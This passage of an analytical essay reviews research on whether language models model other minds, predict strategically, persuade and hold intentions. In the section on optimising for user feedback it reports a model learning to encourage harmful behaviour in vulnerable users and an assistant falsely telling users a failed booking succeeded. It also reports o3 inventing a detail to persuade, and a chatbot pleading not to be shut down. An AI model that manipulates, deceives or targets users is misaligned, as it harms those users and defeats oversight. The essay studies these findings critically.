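| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

(Scores can slightly exceed 1 because of chance in the deals.) Once GPT-5.4 and Sonnet were given the strategy, they exploited it almost perfectly. They clearly didn't have the difficulty that LLAMA-3 70B had in Riemer and colleagues' experiments, where it often chose a losing reply to a known move. In the hidden matches, they lacked only information about the opponent. Llama 3.3 did no better with that information than without it. A single deal gives a player very little to learn from, so the experiment doesn't show whether the stronger models could have worked out the strategies over repeated play.

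One of the generated games shows how equilibrium play can lose chips. It uses a jack, a queen and a king, and both players know who holds the queen. A player who bets against the queen therefore has either the jack or the king. In equilibrium, this player always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack nine times out of 13, so the holder of the queen does equally well by calling or folding. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra both found this equilibrium. But hardly any players in the tournament bluffed, so GPT-5.4 did well by folding the queen. Astra lost six chips each time it bluffed against Llama 3.3, which always called with the queen. A player who knew that Llama always called would never have bluffed, but Astra had no way to identify its opponent.

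### Two coders with different ideas of a model

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can gain from knowing what kind of opponent it faces. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played repeated matches against one another and against simple programs. In each round, players earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator 0. After each phase, the more successful players gained copies and the less successful lost them. The models knew the chance that each round would be the last, and had to write a rationale before every move, producing 31,949 in total.

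When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 2.2% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 95.7%. Gemini grew from two copies to 16 out of 24, and GPT-4o mini died out. But when a game is likely to end so soon, defecting is the better choice against almost any opponent, so Gemini didn't need insight into its opponents to succeed. In most of its coded rationales from that tournament, Gemini didn't model the opponent at all.

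Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models code a random tenth of the rationales for whether they modelled the opponent. The Gemini coder found opponent modelling in 73.0% and the Claude coder in 85.5%. They agreed on 86.6% of the sample, but a standard measure that corrects for chance agreement was 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed systematically, with Gemini counting a rationale only if it stated a hypothesis about the opponent, such as "they seem to be playing tit-for-tat", and Claude also counting any reasoning that depended on the opponent's past moves, such as "they cooperated, so I will too".

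The looser definition, the Claude coder's, counts reacting to an opponent as modelling it. Tit-for-tat, one of the simple programs in the same tournaments, copies the other player's last move and has no expectation about what that player will do next. If it could write down its reason ("they defected, so I will"), the Claude coder would still count that as modelling the opponent.

The stricter definition excludes tit-for-tat but includes a program called Bayesian. This program tracks four possible strategies (tit-for-tat, always cooperating, always defecting, and cooperating until the first defection), updates the probability of each after every move, and plays the best response to the most likely one. If an opponent cooperates, the program defects once, and the opponent cooperates again, "always cooperating" becomes the most likely strategy because tit-for-tat would have retaliated. The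 program can then safely keep defecting. In the tournament with the newer models and a 10% chance of ending after each round, Bayesian grew from two copies to seven, while Gemini stayed at two and GPT-4o mini reached three.

The Bayesian program models its opponent, but its four hypotheses are all rules of behaviour, without reference to beliefs or desires. So even the stricter coder was looking for something less than theory of mind. Suppose an organiser wrongly tells an opponent who has copied every move so far that the next round is the last. A player who only thinks "this is tit-for-tat" will expect another copied move, while one who tracks the opponent's beliefs will expect a defection. None of these tournaments included this game version of the Sally test.

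### Does the written reasoning drive the move?

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the rationales are part of how the models decide. A language model generates text in order, so the rationale is already in its context when it chooses a move and could influence that choice. However, the match history is also in its context, and the model could base its choice on that alone.

They also point to correlations between modelling the opponent and retaliating. After an opponent defected, OpenAI's models retaliated in 76.2% of cases where the rationale modelled the opponent and in none where it didn't, though the published percentages imply only about 23 rationales of the second kind. The correlation may also come partly from the definition of modelling, because a model that retaliates will usually give the opponent's defection as its reason, and the looser definition counts that alone as modelling.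 Gemini retaliated in 84.9% of cases even when it didn't model the opponent, compared with 96.6% when it did.

Mistakes in a model's reasoning can provide evidence about whether that reasoning guides its moves. In the tournament where each round had a 75% chance of being the last, Gemini once calculated that a match would last four rounds on average, when the right figure is 1.33. It then cooperated, which it hardly ever did under those conditions. The mistaken calculation may have led Gemini to cooperate. But Gemini may also have been inclined to cooperate already and produced a calculation that supported doing so, and one example isn't enough to tell which happened.

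The other studies give mixed results. In trials where models saw only past moves, Zhang and Sarkar counted how often a model wrote that the opponent was reasoning about the model's choice. All four models were more accurate when they wrote this. Sonnet was correct in 40.3% of these trials and 19.3% of the others, and DeepSeek in 21.4% and 10.4%. A clear record of past moves could explain this, since it makes the opponent's reasoning easier to describe and the right move easier to find. Zhang and Sarkar add that the better models wrote such statements more often, but their figures don't support this. Sonnet wrote them in 6% of trials and was correct in about 21% overall, while DeepSeek wrote them in 66% and was correct in about 18%.

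Shadarevian and colleagues had a language model score the reasoning behind 9,778 moves. More reasoning about the player's own cards went with larger winnings in games where private information mattered most, and more planning went with larger winnings in games where later play mattered most. More reasoning about the opponent did not go with larger winnings in games where the best move depended most on the opponent. The players had almost no information about their opponents, which makes this result less surprising. When the researchers let four families of models reason more, all four won more on average, but the improvement was statistically reliable in only one family, where it depended on three games. That experiment changed the total amount of reasoning, so it does not show which part of the reasoning helped.

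Riemer and colleagues came closer to a direct test when they put Mixtral's own, mostly correct predictions into its prompt and found that it still played badly. Newer models may use such predictions much better, as the experiment with disclosed strategies suggests. To test whether a newer model's own written reasoning affects its moves, researchers could stop the model just before it moves and change "they seem to be playing tit-for-tat" to "they seem to cooperate whatever I do", leaving the record of past moves unchanged. If the model then defects more often, and an irrelevant edit of the same size does not have this effect, the sentence about the opponent influences the move.

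## From predicting an agent to influencing it

A player who predicts an opponent's move uses the prediction to choose a reply. An assistant can do the same with its user, and its reply may also change what the user believes or wants.

### Four uses of one user model

Suppose the novice is about to unscrew the gas pipe and the assistant's task is to get her to stop. It has two replies to choose from. One explains that a handle in line with the pipe means the tap is open. The other offers her a cheap engineer. The assistant's user model allows for two reasons why she is going ahead, and gives the chance that each reply stops her:

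| Why she is going ahead | Chance | Stops after the explanation | Stops after the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| She believes the gas is off | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| She has doubts but wants to save the engineer's fee | 40% | 20% | 70% |

The assistant can use this model just to forecast what she will do next. If it hasn't picked a reply yet and sends each one half the time, the chance that she stops is 57%.

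It can also forecast what she would do after each reply. The explanation would stop her with a probability of $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 62\%$, and the offer with a probability of $0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 52\%$.

It can then choose its reply by these forecasts, and send the explanation.

Or it can first ask her why she thinks it is safe to go on. If her answer reveals the reason, the assistant can send the reply that suits that reason, and the chance that she stops rises to $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 82\%$. Asking helps only because the two reasons call for different replies. But it also takes time, and if the chance that she unscrews the pipe before answering is more than about 24%, the assistant does better to explain at once.

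A parts dealer's assistant could make the same calculations to sell her a valve she doesn't need, because they don't depend on whether the outcome is good for her.

### Where mere prediction ends

The line between predicting and influencing is best drawn where the assistant starts using its forecast to choose a reply. Until then, the novice would read the same message even if the forecast were wrong or missing. Once the assistant relies on the forecast, an error in the user model can change what she reads. For example, if it put the chance that she believes the gas is off at 45% instead of 60%, it would send the offer.

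Forecasting the effect of a reply takes more than observing what usually follows it, so one could argue for drawing the line between prediction and influence earlier. Suppose assistants have mostly offered engineers to frightened users who were going to stop anyway. Their records would make the offer look very effective, even though it would stop few other users. To forecast the effect of making the offer, an assistant has to separate what the offer does from the reasons for making it. This requires different knowledge from predicting what usually follows, but it is still prediction, because an assistant that has only forecast the effect of a reply has not yet influenced the user.

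Others might say that a system moves from prediction to influence only when it asks questions. A shop's website already uses predictions to choose the advert each visitor is most likely to click, yet it seems to have little social ability. Asking a question because the answer would change the reply requires a system to take account of what it doesn't know about a person. That makes it better evidence that the system attributes mental states, particularly when the question is about what the person believes. But the advert program still does more than predict, even if it attributes nothing to anyone, so influence should be assessed separately from attribution.

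One could also deny that there is a line at all. Choosing only adds the rule "send the reply with the highest number", which a one-line program could apply to forecasts made elsewhere. That is true of the component that makes the forecasts, but the novice is dealing with the whole assistant, including the rule. (Whether choosing in this way amounts to intending the result depends on more than the choice itself.)

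### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can also influence people when nobody chose it for that purpose. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. In their example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in their survey of the field that traffic forecasts can have the opposite effect. If a service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and make it busier.

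The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that published economic forecasts were bound to invalidate themselves. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Suppose 80% of drivers take a road when the service predicts that nobody will, and 30% when it predicts that everybody will, with a steady decline in between. If the forecast is $\hat{y}$, the share that takes the road is

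$$y = 0.8 - 0.5\hat{y}$$

and a forecast of about 53% is correct after everyone has read it. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves a modern version of the result. Accurate prediction of social events is always possible, however the predictions affect people, but the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

In the boiler case, the prediction that the novice will unscrew the pipe is most useful if it leads to a warning that stops her, which makes the prediction false. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives a similar medical example, in which doctors predict a condition in time to prevent it and so make their own prediction wrong.

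They can also pull in the same direction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that a system scored only on accuracy has two ways to do well. Let $\phi$ be the model now in use and $\theta$ a possible replacement. Let $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the way people behave under each. The average error of $\theta$ once it is in use is

$$\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) = \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))\big]$$

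The first term on the right is small if the new model predicts people well as they already are, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning. The bracket is negative if the new model makes people behave in ways it predicts better, which they call steering. For example, if a viewer is equally likely to watch a video or ignore it, any forecast has an average loss of at least one bit. If the service displays the video so prominently that the viewer watches it 90% of the time, the viewer becomes more predictable and the loss can fall to 0.47 bits.

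Ordinary retraining doesn't reward this directly. Developers collect data under the current model and fit a new one to them as if people's behaviour were fixed, so they reduce only the first term. Retraining can still settle on a model that fits the behaviour that model produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

Performative prediction therefore isn't enough for strategic use, even though it influences the person being predicted. The bank's forecast affects the applicant, but the bank didn't choose that forecast in order to make her default.

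### Learning which users to flatter

Steering becomes more of a concern when developers reward a language model for how users respond to it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct talk with the simulated users, trained it towards the replies those users liked and away from those they disliked, and repeated the cycle.

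In one setting, users talked to a chatbot therapist about problems such as the temptation to take drugs, and some approved of replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users approved of such replies, the model learned to encourage those users while still giving the others appropriate advice.

Even such a small group can affect what training rewards. Suppose 980 of 1,000 users approve only of sound advice and the other 20 approve only of encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice pleases 980 users, but only a model that can tell the two groups apart can please all 1,000, so training rewards the use of any cue that separates them. In the main experiment, the cue was background information implying that the user was gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the exact cue didn't matter.

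The result shows that a model can learn to influence different users differently, but it doesn't show that the model forecasts their reactions. Training reinforced whichever replies had received approval after certain user descriptions. The model may have simply learned to link "dependent user" with "encouragement", which would have the same consequences for the user as forecasting their reactions.

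One assistant learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when its booking tool had failed. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking. Trial and error could also have produced this behavior, even though it looks like a plan to change what the user wants. In a separate test with the therapy setting, the trained model's written reasoning sometimes showed a willingness to manipulate users, usually for their supposed benefit. Williams and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its replies.

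Other language models played all the users, and real people may be harder to sort or less easily pleased. The conversations used in training were only one or two exchanges long. Training on such short conversations offers little reward for asking questions, because a question usually helps only in a later exchange. Attempts to train over as many as ten steps were unstable and did not produce much more harm.

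### Getting Harold to the food truck

Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022), in *Planning with Theory of Mind*, argue that psychologists have concentrated too much on prediction, when people also use theory of mind to plan how to change what others think and do. In their main example, Harold wants lunch from a food truck. He saw it in the north car park this morning, but it has since moved to the south one. His friend Grace can predict that he will go north from the rule that Harold goes wherever he last saw the truck. The familiar objection to the Sally test is that a similar rule is enough to pass it.

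The rule doesn't tell Grace how to get Harold to go south. Suppose he uses the south door only when the truck is in the south car park. Grace can then predict where he is going when he uses that door, but urging him through it wouldn't work, because he would walk round the building to the north. She has to change his belief, for example by getting him to look out of a south window.

Suppose Grace also wants to keep the truck's location from their colleague Luke. She could announce that there are free T-shirts in the south car park. Both men would believe her, but only Harold wants a T-shirt, so only he would go, and he would find the truck there. Hardly anyone has used an announcement about T-shirts to direct a person to Lebanese food, so Grace would not get the idea from past experience. She can work it out by considering which belief would combine with the men's desires to send only Harold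 there.

Ho and colleagues contrast this with habit. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain phrase, she may come to use it more often without expecting anything in particular. Habit guides her choice of action without any prediction. A model of correlations alone would let her predict what Harold will do, but it would be a poor guide to action. A causal model of the mind helps with both prediction and action, but using one takes more effort. Habit would be enough to explain the targeting that Williams and colleagues found, and it also describes the part of Riemer and colleagues' tabular learner that chose the moves.

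Later researchers distinguish three kinds of theory of mind. Associative theory of mind links cues about mental states to behaviour. Causal theory of mind treats mental states as causes that one could change. Planning theory of mind uses that causal understanding during an interaction to plan how to change another agent's mental states.

The division is less sharp for a language model than for Grace. The model's training text contains many conversations in which people try to change each other's minds, along with what happened next. The model could learn from these that pointing to a window corrects mistakes about what is outside without learning why, much as a doctor can know that a drug works without knowing how. Success with familiar methods is therefore weak evidence of causal theory of mind, and success with a method as unusual as the T-shirt lie would be better evidence.

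### A target that only responds to facts

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) uses a persuasion game called MindGames as its test. A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, for example on AI policy. Each proposal raises, lowers or does not change each of three things, such as development speed, safety and public trust, which makes nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine and has to get the target to choose a particular proposal.

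The target lacks four of the facts and at first prefers a proposal the persuader doesn't want. If it learns a particular two of them, it switches to the persuader's choice, but if it learns all four, it prefers the third proposal. Suppose the persuader wants A and the target, which likes both speed and public trust, prefers C. The target switches to A after learning that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. If it also learns that B increases both speed and trust, it chooses B.

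In the first experiments, the target was a program that treated every fact it was told as true and always chose the best proposal given its values and information. It said what it knew and liked only when asked, and charm had no effect on its choices. The persuader could see what the target knew and valued in the "revealed" condition, but had to ask in the "hidden" condition. The revealed condition therefore tests whether the persuader can choose what to tell the target by predicting how it will respond. The hidden condition also tests whether the persuader asks for the information needed to make that prediction.

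Disclosing facts at random seldom works. A persuader who picks $n$ facts at random, with repeats allowed, wins with probability

$$P_{\text{win}} = \left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^n \left[1 - 2\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^n + \left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^n\right]$$

The first factor is the chance of avoiding the two harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance that both helpful facts come up if the harmful ones don't. The probability peaks at 7.5% with six facts. Players were tested against a slightly stricter 10%.

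The 124 human participants succeeded in 29% of hidden games and 22% of revealed ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model trained to reason at length before answering, succeeded in 78% of revealed games but didn't reliably beat the 10% baseline in hidden ones. The published figures for its hidden score are inconsistent, since its reported gain from seeing the target's mind implies 10%, while its reported gap to the human score implies 18%. The higher figure would make the gap between o1-preview and people in hidden games smaller, although people still did reliably better.

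The low human scores need explaining, since adults have a theory of mind. Some participants never won in up to five attempts, while others won every time. Moore and colleagues suspect that many had trouble reading and understanding the instructions. A persuader may also have to keep track of up to 17 pieces of information. People did no better when they could see what the target knew and wanted, so finding this out can't have been their only difficulty, though the comparison is imperfect because the researchers had to rerun the revealed condition later after an error. A model might also fail this game for reasons unrelated to theory of mind.

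### What happened when the prompt encouraged questions

To find out why the models failed, Moore and colleagues changed the hidden game and ran 20 games of each version. A hint that it might want to ask about the target's preferences did not help o1-preview, but an example of a successful game raised its success rate to 60%. When it had to pick from a set list of actions on each turn, either disclosing a fact or asking about the target's mind, it won 80% of its games, about the same share as in the revealed condition.

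Twenty games is a small sample, but 16 wins would be very unlikely for a player whose true success rate was below 50%. So o1-preview could ask the right questions and use the answers. It therefore seems more likely that models fail because they don't treat the target's unknown beliefs and values as worth finding out than because, as the researchers suggest, they have no causal representation of the target's mind.

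However, the example and the list of actions give away the crucial idea that the player has to ask questions. Working this out is part of what the hidden game tests, and people did so from the ordinary instructions at least some of the time. In the altered versions, models without training in extended reasoning asked many more questions but won no more often, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 improved only with the list of actions.

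### From a bot to people

In 2026 the researchers tested o3, a newer OpenAI reasoning model, in three experiments, reported in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). The first used the rational bot as the target again and compared o3 with the human scores from 2025. In the second, people played the target with values the researchers had assigned to them, and earned a bonus for the best choice. In the third, people played the target again but acted on their own values, which the researchers had estimated with a survey. The table shows how often each persuader succeeded.

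| Target | Humans, hidden | o3, hidden | Humans, revealed | o3, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own values | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

Against the bot, o3 did no better than chance when it had to discover the target's mind. This weakness disappeared with human targets, but in the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, o3 reliably outperformed human persuaders only in the revealed conditions. The differences in the hidden conditions, 51% against 34% and 43% against 37%, could be due to chance. The 94% comes from 18 games, and o3's lead there narrowly misses the usual significance threshold after correction for the number of hypotheses tested ($p = 0.051$).

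The samples were small partly because the researchers excluded games in which the proposal a target chose before the conversation didn't fit that person's values. This removed 182 of the 366 completed games with assigned values and 224 of the 370 with people's own values. With those games included, o3's lead in the third experiment was reliable in both conditions.

The check also reveals a problem with the baseline. If the 182 failures came from people guessing among three proposals, about 91 others would have guessed right and stayed in, making up half of the retained games. Someone who guesses again at the end picks the persuader's proposal a third of the time, whatever the persuader says. The 7.5% baseline for these experiments is based on random disclosure to the bot, so it is too low for such people. Against a one-in-three baseline, human persuaders in the hidden conditions may have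 had little effect. o3's 51% still looks like real persuasion, but its 43% in 23 games does not clearly exceed guessing. A control group that received no persuasion would have shown how often people pick the persuader's proposal anyway.

### Did o3 persuade without planning over a mind?

Moore and colleagues argue that persuasion can succeed without planning theory of mind, because o3 showed none against the bot but still persuaded people. To support this, they calculate what the rational bot would have chosen after the disclosures made to people. In the hidden condition with assigned values, o3 persuaded 51% of people but would have persuaded the bot in only 2% of games. Human persuaders' success rate would also have fallen, from 34% to 2%, so people were rarely persuaded by a well-chosen pair of facts.

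Part of the difference is that people were more accommodating. When two proposals were equally good, the bot stuck with its earlier preference, whereas a person could give way without losing anything. People also volunteered what they cared about. With assigned values, they never made a choice that was worse for them than the bot's, and in 19% of games they made a better one, so they were not simply making mistakes.

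Another part is that people could respond to things o3 said that the bot could not register. In one published conversation about ocean energy, o3 told a person that 2% of the project's revenue would pay for restoring kelp beds and coral. o3 invented this detail, as the game had specified only whether each proposal would raise, lower or not affect three broad outcomes. The detail would not affect the bot, but it could well reassure somebody who cares about the sea.

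The researchers' own figures give little support to their further suggestion that o3 succeeded by flooding people with information. With human targets, the number of different facts a persuader disclosed did not predict success, and when values were assigned, longer messages were associated with less success. o3's advantage in that experiment remained after the researchers accounted for both factors.

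The claim that o3 didn't plan using anyone's mental states is harder to accept. In the revealed game, where it was given the bot's beliefs and values, o3 won 65% of the time by disclosing facts that would change the bot's choice and withholding others that would spoil the effect. Moore and colleagues say that matching facts to stated preferences, which they call associative, would be enough to do this. But a player who works out how new information will combine with someone's beliefs and values to produce a choice is doing much of what Grace does, even if the player was told those beliefs and values. Moore and colleagues also consider the possibility that o3 is good at working out what to disclose but bad at eliciting what it needs to know.

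o3 did ask questions in hidden games against the bot, averaging 4.7 compared with 6.1 for people, but it disclosed an average of 5.3 facts, compared with 2.5 for people. In one failed game, it opened by announcing that its proposal would speed up development and raise public trust. It didn't ask about the bot's values until its fourth message, then learned that the bot disliked both effects. By then it couldn't take those facts back. This suggests that o3 planned badly over several turns, but it may still have had some causal understanding of beliefs and desires.

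The comparison with the bot also misses some kinds of planning. It counts disclosed facts and holds the target's values fixed, so a persuader who deliberately changed what someone cared about would get no credit. In another conversation about ocean energy, a person told o3 that she cared most about the health of the oceans, and o3 replied by explaining how its proposal would help reefs and kelp. o3 could have been using a stock argument or following a plan based on what she had just said.

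The conclusion that persuasion can succeed without planning theory of mind is still very plausible, since a leaflet can persuade people its author has never met. The experiments also show that a model's success at persuasion is not good evidence that it has planning theory of mind, but they don't show that o3 persuaded these particular people without it.

### Newer models and other persuasion studies

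The version of o3 in these experiments dates from April 2025, and its failure against the bot is weak evidence about the much stronger models released since. The altered games suggest that the weakness may not be deep. A model that learned to ask what the target knew and valued before sharing its facts could succeed nearly as often in hidden games as in revealed ones.

There is also evidence that language models other than o3 are persuasive. Moore and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models persuaded people more effectively than other people did, and one that suggests models can influence charitable donations. But we can't tell from the amount raised whether a model chose its argument to suit a particular donor's beliefs or used one that would have persuaded almost anyone.

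## Whether strategic prediction requires intentions

The boiler assistant predicts strategically when it compares an explanation with the offer of an engineer and sends whichever is more likely to stop the novice. Does it also intend to stop her? There is a short argument that it need not:

1. Strategic prediction is forecasting how others would respond to each of one's options and choosing accordingly.
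2. A system can do this for an objective that training has fixed or that somebody has supplied from outside.
3. A genuine intention requires something more than this.
4. Therefore a system can predict strategically without genuine intentions.

The conclusion is only that a system can predict strategically without having intentions. One such system would establish this, but would leave open whether any particular language model has intentions. The argument also assumes that a strategic predictor can lack the "something more" that intentions require. If every strategic predictor happened to have it, the conclusion would be false even though the premises were true.

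### Choosing, and whose objective it is

A system can "choose accordingly" just by following the one-line rule of picking the option with the highest number. A critic can object that choosing accordingly already implies intentions, because people who pick an option for its likely effect normally intend that effect. But a critic who counts following this rule as having an intention is disputing the claim that intention requires something more.

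A program can predict strategically even if its objective was supplied from outside. A critic can say that the objective belongs to whoever supplied it, so the programmer is the strategist and the program is a tool. But a chess programmer supplies the aim of winning, while the program makes the forecasts and selects the moves, often well enough to beat the programmer, and the definition requires nothing else. An outside origin doesn't rule out intentions either, since people get many of their aims from evolution and upbringing.

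A trained system may also pursue something other than what its developers rewarded. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) discuss an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers later put it in front of the agent, the agent ignored it and ran on to the end. A version trained with coins in many places did collect them. We therefore can't infer a system's objective from its reward alone. But the premise requires only that some objective governs the choice, and reaching the end of the level is an objective too.

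### Commitment to a plan

The philosopher Michael Bratman treats intentions as commitments to plans. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to visit her brother in Leeds on Saturday. She now has to work out how to get there, so she looks up trains. Her decision also rules out conflicting plans, so when a friend suggests a concert on Saturday, she declines without weighing it against the visit. She doesn't keep reconsidering the trip, although she would if her brother fell ill. Merely preferring Leeds to a concert would not have these effects.

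A system that compares all its options afresh before every action can predict strategically without committing to a plan. Bratman argued that people need plans partly because they have too little time to think this way and must coordinate with other people and with their own later actions. An AI system that works on a task for weeks faces similar constraints, so it may need commitments in practice to carry out long, complicated strategies. The argument that strategic prediction doesn't require intentions is therefore strongest for single moves and replies.

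### Acting for the sake of an outcome

Ward and colleagues' causal definition of intention is much less demanding. In their definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if a different action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were going to burn anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

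In simplified form, let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, $\hat{\pi}$ an alternative and $U$ the agent's utility. The agent intends the outcomes $Y$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{Y_\pi}]$$

where $U_{Y_\pi}$ is the utility when $Y$ turns out as it would have under $\pi$, and if no smaller set of outcomes satisfies the inequality. The full definition also takes account of circumstances. A video app doesn't intend a user to keep watching if the user has fallen asleep with the app running, because that would have happened whatever it recommended.

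In the boiler case, the explanation stops the novice 62% of the time and the offer 52%. If each success is worth one point, the explanation is worth 0.10 more on average. If the offer were guaranteed to stop her whenever the explanation would have, it would be worth at least 0.62, and the assistant would have no reason to prefer the explanation. By Ward and colleagues' definition, the assistant therefore intends to stop her. The same holds whenever an expected response determines which of two options a system chooses. So if their definition is right, strategic prediction involves intention and the third premise is false.

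They also claim that the definition captures commitment because it applies to a whole policy, including the agent's future decisions. This notion is much thinner than Bratman's. The woman going to Leeds keeps to her plan on Thursday although she could change her mind, whereas an agent that settles its whole policy in a single decision never has to decide again.

Since researchers can rarely inspect what a system believes and values, Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test in which they fix the outcome and see whether the system acts differently. They prove that the test agrees with their definition of intention for a system that responds optimally to every such change and changes its action only when it gains by doing so. They also tried the test on GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 said to call for emergency help and not to self-treat.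 When the same message added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues count this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to seek medical help.

That is weak evidence of a goal. A thermostat also switches off the heating if the sun has already warmed the room, and GPT-4 may have learned which advice goes with which situation. Ward and colleagues also report a more awkward result, in which GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. They suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions at first, or that the addition changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. The added sentence named the explosive, which could explain the refusal under either suggestion. A control message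 that named the explosive without claiming to know how to make it would have helped to isolate the cause.

### The concept of belief and original meaning

Donald Davidson set a much stricter requirement for having intentions. He argued that nobody can have beliefs without the concept of belief, which includes understanding that beliefs can be mistaken. Intentions depend on beliefs about what one's actions will do, so a creature without this concept has no intentions either. If Davidson is right, intentions require a theory of mind, and the evidence about false beliefs is directly relevant to whether a language model could have intentions. On a strict reading, though, his view implies that a three-year-old who can't yet understand Sally's mistake has no intentions, even when she drags a chair across the kitchen to reach the biscuits.

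John Searle's requirement concerns intentionality, which means being about something and covers beliefs as well as intentions. A shopping list is about milk only because people read and write it that way, which Searle called derived intentionality. People's thoughts have original intentionality, because they are about things without needing an interpreter. Searle denied that running a program is enough to produce this, so a chess program's goal of checkmate would exist only for its users. Under this requirement, the argument's conclusion follows easily, but no probe or behavioural test could ever be evidence that a program has original intentionality.

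Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, survey theories of representation that programs are more likely to satisfy. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could use probes to read the state of each square from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%, and could change its moves by editing those activations. The model also played equally well in a quarter of the game that they had left out of its training. On one family of theories, a state represents something if a process of selection has given it the function of tracking that thing. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is such a process, so the activations could represent the board even if nobody interprets them. This is a reasonable answer to Searle about representation, but a system can represent a board without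 intending to do anything about it.

### Dennett's answer: there is nothing more

Daniel Dennett, whose puppet-show example helped to inspire the false-belief test, argued that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them to it reliably predicts what it does. He thought it a mistake to look for a further fact about whether it *really* has them. For example, one could predict a chess program's next move from its electronics or its code, but it is far easier to assume that the program wants to win, knows the position and will choose a sensible move. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. On his view, a strategic predictor clearly has intentions, since one predicts what it does by assuming that it pursues its objective sensibly.

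The CoinRun agent shows why the meaning of "reliably" matters. An observer who had seen only the training levels could have predicted the agent's behavior there perfectly by assuming it wanted the coin. Dennett could reply that this attribution fails once the coin moves, and that "it wants to reach the end" predicts better. But then the evidence for an intention has to include situations the system has not yet met, and observers disagree about those situations for language models.

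Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability across prompts as the most serious obstacle to crediting language models with beliefs, desires and intentions. A slight change to a prompt can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see its outputs as means to one end. They consider two replies. The first is that each conversation might produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. The second is that the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and seem inconsistent because it doesn't always say what it believes. The first reply seems better, because the second risks fitting almost any behavior. Almost any answer might please somebody, and any contradiction could count as a lie.

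Goldstein and Levinstein cite, as evidence for plans, a study in which earlier versions of ChatGPT played games about dividing money. Having played one role changed how the models played the other. GPT-4, for example, demanded less as the responder if it had previously been the proposer. They see this as a sign of game-theoretic ability, but the earlier role does not change the payoffs in the new game, so the models may only have been reacting to the preceding text. They call the case for action inconclusive. Their paper predates most of the evidence from agents that work for hours or days, which is more relevant to stability than a few rounds of a game.

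### Playing someone who intends

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot that pleads not to be switched off is only playing a character with that aim or, more strictly, simulating many possible characters at once. An actor playing Macbeth similarly portrays an intention to kill Duncan without having it. According to a footnote in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), people can therefore use human terms for these systems with some impunity if they treat the behaviour as role-play.

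The comparison to role play fits a pretrained model, which can continue a text as one author or another. It fits less well when the performance has real effects. A man who poses as a bank official on the telephone and talks a pensioner into transferring her savings has defrauded her, because he has an intention of his own. The role-play view implies that a language model has no intentions of its own. But Shanahan and his co-authors wrote about models before fine-tuning, and they concede that reinforcement learning may start to break down the distinction between the simulator and its characters. If training rewards a model for finishing tasks whatever character it is playing, the model could acquire a tendency to finish tasks that doesn't belong to any particular character.

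### A chess program and Cicero

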